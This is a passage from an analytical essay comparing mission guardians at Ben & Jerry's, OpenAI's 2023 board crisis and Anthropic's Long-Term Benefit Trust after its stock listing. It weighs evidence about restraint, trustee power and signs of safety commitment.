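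For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The independent directors sometimes got their way. By their own account, they objected in 2008 to a plan to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever kept it open.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors wanted to end sales in the occupied Palestinian territories. The licensee apparently couldn't stop selling there while still selling in Israel, because Israeli law forbids businesses to refuse customers because of where they live. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a sentence to the announcement promising that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel. The directors had not agreed to that sentence and sent NBC their own statement.

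Opponents then boycotted Unilever, and several American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. An activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever went to court. Gioino reported that Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, which took $20 billion to $26 billion off its market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling in Israel and the territories permanently, so the directors had helped bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025.

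These facts support a narrower conclusion than Fried and Reiter draw. Other events also affected Unilever's shares, including its failed £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, which became public within those six months. The licensee was already selling in the territories and would probably have continued if the directors had done nothing, so the real loss for the mission was the directors' say over future renewals.

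The most useful lesson for Anthropic is about the limits of the directors' mandate. Fried and Reiter point out that Ben & Jerry's historical mission covered matters such as sustainable farming and charity, and that its articles called the mission "nonpartisan". They think the decision about Israel went beyond it. If directors can stretch a mission that specific, a mission to benefit "humanity" puts hardly any limits on Anthropic's trustees.

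### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's directors still controlled the for-profit company in which investors held stakes. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within four days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

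Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" as well. The investors nearly lost everything, and OpenAI may have become less safe. Altman stayed, while researchers with a reputation for caution, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, eventually left and founded competitors. Gioino noted that neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their new company mission guardians.

This reading assumes that the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. OpenAI commissioned that review after most of the directors involved had left, so it doesn't settle the question. But former directors have also testified in court that Altman misled them. Ordinary boards dismiss chief executives they no longer trust, and if that is what happened, the case is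 weaker evidence about mission guardians than Fried and Reiter suggest.

Whether OpenAI became less safe is also uncertain. The nonprofit's safety committee now has written authority to halt releases, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026. Still, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and nobody knows whether the committee would use its power against Altman.

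The Harvard note uses the same events as evidence of guardians doing too little, because Microsoft and the staff forced the board to reverse its decision. The two readings are compatible, since the directors took a drastic step and then could not sustain it. Something similar happened at Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians could announce a decision but Unilever ran the business.

### How much two failures prove

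Fried and Reiter know of only three companies where guardians can override investors and the mission conflicts sharply with profit. Anthropic is one, and the other two have each had a crisis. They say such guardians might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. This is a reason to check the details of that account, but not to dismiss it.

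Two cases are too few to estimate how often guardians fail, and they are not compared with ordinary boards, which also make ruinous decisions. A bigger limitation is that Fried and Reiter leave out the drug company Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey because their missions fit well with making money. Both companies have outside investors but are controlled by a foundation or trust. Leaving them out selects for cases where guardians and investors conflict.

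The cases do show that it can happen, and that guardians who act against a company's management may lose even when they have the legal power to win. The guardians at both companies lacked management's support, and the LTBT's directors would face the same difficulty in a dispute with Anthropic's founders.

### Does the case for Anthropic's design survive the listing?

In May 2026 Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic had the best of the three designs, because a supermajority of stockholders could end the LTBT and remove its directors. They called this power a kill switch and expected it to work mainly as a threat. If investors strongly disliked a plan, Fried told Gioino, "I expect the guardians will back off." This protection for investors would also make it harder for the guardians to defend the mission.

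The S-1 appeared five months later. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can now overrule the LTBT by acting together, final control has passed to them.

| | Ben & Jerry's, from 2000 | OpenAI, in 2023 | Anthropic, after listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians | Nine of eleven directors | The nonprofit's directors | The LTBT's trustees |
| What they control | Social mission and brand | The whole company, including the choice of chief executive | The election of four of seven directors |
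| Who else can remove them | Nobody | Nobody | The founders with the employees, on Mowshowitz's reading |

Suppose the LTBT's directors want to hold back a profitable model for a year. If the founders object, they and the staff can threaten to end the trust, which helps investors even though they no longer control that threat. If the founders agree with the directors, investors can only sell their shares or bring a lawsuit they will probably lose. Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" when investors have no kill switch. Anthropic's guardians now fit that description on this reading, although Fried and Reiter predicted in May that few companies would deliberately choose such an arrangement.

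The new rules could also make guardians more likely to do too little. The founders might want to release a model when the LTBT's directors want to stop them. The trustees exist to check the founders, but the founders hold half of the power to remove the trustees. Under the old rules, the trustees had to worry about investors, who might at least have disagreed with each other.

The reasoning behind the kill switch therefore holds only where the founders' interests match those of investors. Their financial interests match fairly well for now, because the founders own about an eighth of the shares, but they will match less well once the founders have given most of those shares away. After Class F ends, investors may regain a real say in any override, depending on what role employees' votes still have.

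### The replies

Anthropic argues that the conflict between its mission and its investors is smaller than critics think. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show "that it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and to get AI companies to compete on safety. If that is right, Anthropic resembles Novo Nordisk more than Ben & Jerry's, and its guardians will rarely have to choose between the two.

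Safety can help sell Anthropic's models, because businesses want models that follow instructions and keep data safe. Anthropic has grown very fast while presenting itself as the careful company, but that doesn't show that customers were paying for caution, since they may have just liked how well Claude writes code. Unlike work that makes a product more reliable, work on a danger that might appear in three years, or that would mostly affect people who aren't customers, usually doesn't pay for itself.

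Some safety researchers reject the claim altogether. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed." On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. They object that a careful company at the front of a race still makes the race faster.

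Another reply is that listing exposes Anthropic to public scrutiny. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker in a discussion of OpenAI that it is hard to judge how well such companies are governed because "they're not required to make very much public." Listing partly solves this. Without the S-1, outsiders might not know that Anthropic had failed to notice an acceleration in its own research, or that it had since met its safety threshold. But the closest readers of filings are looking for risks to their money, and board minutes and internal arguments about whether a model is safe enough remain private.

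### The call for a slowdown

In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Kreps also said that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Anthropic has passed at least one such test. In February it lost government business, and later a court ruling, over its refusal to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with "bold stands", some at substantial cost, though he still considers its safety culture inadequate. But Anthropic was private when it took its stand against the Pentagon, and the dispute was about how a customer may use Claude, so it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic would build models more slowly.

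Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposed a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

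Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic will let evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down alone. He also described its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and noted Anthropic's warning that it would lose to its rivals if this failed. A law like the one Amodei proposes would therefore restrict work that this plan depends on. Because the waiting period applies to research rather than sales, it would slow Anthropic down before it reduced revenue.

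Obeying such a law would be a much greater burden than asking for it, so Anthropic loses almost nothing by asking unless the law has a good chance of passing. The details can even favour the company. An earlier Anthropic draft bill, which leaked, would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz doubted it was better than no bill at all. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

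Refusing to slow down unilaterally is also weak evidence of greed. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies do society little good, because rivals without guardians will take whatever opportunities those companies give up. If Anthropic stopped for six months and its competitors did not, the world might get equally powerful models from companies that took less care. A board could therefore refuse to stop whether it cared only about the mission or only about profit.

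Anthropic could make it easier to tell the difference by saying in advance which companies would have to slow down with it, how they would verify this, and what it would do if all but one agreed. If rivals might meet those conditions, Anthropic would run a real risk of having to slow down. It could also be sued if it broke the promise, which gives a listed company a reason to stay vague.

### Signs to watch for

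A delayed model release would be good evidence of restraint if the model was finished, a competitor was already selling something similar, and outside evaluators confirmed the safety problem. Most delays will be harder to interpret, because companies also hold models back when they are short of computing power or want a better time to launch. A run of releases on schedule would be little evidence of a lack of restraint, since the models may have been safe enough to release.

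Anthropic might instead loosen the limits on what its models will do. Kreps noted that its models and OpenAI's had become much more careful about dangerous requests, and wondered whether competition from less restricted Chinese models would reverse this. Outsiders can check for such a change by giving each new version the same requests. They should separate requests that could help someone cause serious harm from harmless ones that earlier models refused by mistake, because answering more of the harmless ones is an improvement.

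If a trustee resigns, the reason matters more than the resignation itself. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, left in August to join the company's management, so his departure was hardly a protest. Trustees serve one-year terms, so an unhappy one can leave quietly when the term ends. A public statement of disagreement would be strong evidence of a dispute, though not of who was right. Seats that stay empty for months are easier to interpret, because they weaken the LTBT whatever the cause.

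In February 2026 Anthropic replaced a firm commitment in its safety policy to stop under some conditions. According to *The Trust*, an anonymous web essay and therefore a weak source, the new version calls for stopping only if Anthropic leads the race and the risk of catastrophe is material. The essay also reports an explanation from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, that the strict rule had pressured teams to play down what their models could do. If so, a looser rule may have produced more honest reports. A change would be most worrying if Anthropic made it shortly before a model was due to reach the old limit and no outside reviewer supported it. Public stockholders can't have caused the February change, because Anthropic made it nine months before it listed.

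Departures from the safety teams will be unusually hard to interpret in early 2027 because, as the lock-ups expire, many employees will be able to afford to leave for reasons unrelated to safety. One resignation from a company of more than 5,000 people is little evidence of a safety problem. Several from the same team, with similar public explanations, would be much stronger evidence, particularly if the people leaving gave up unvested shares.

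A sharp fall in the share price after a decision by the LTBT's directors would be a warning sign for investors worried about guardians who do too much. It would show that traders expected the decision to cost the company money, but not that the directors were wrong, because traders don't count harm to people outside the company unless it leads to lawsuits or new laws. If the founders and employees then voted to overrule the LTBT, the size of the employees' majority would be the best available evidence of whether the staff still put the mission first.
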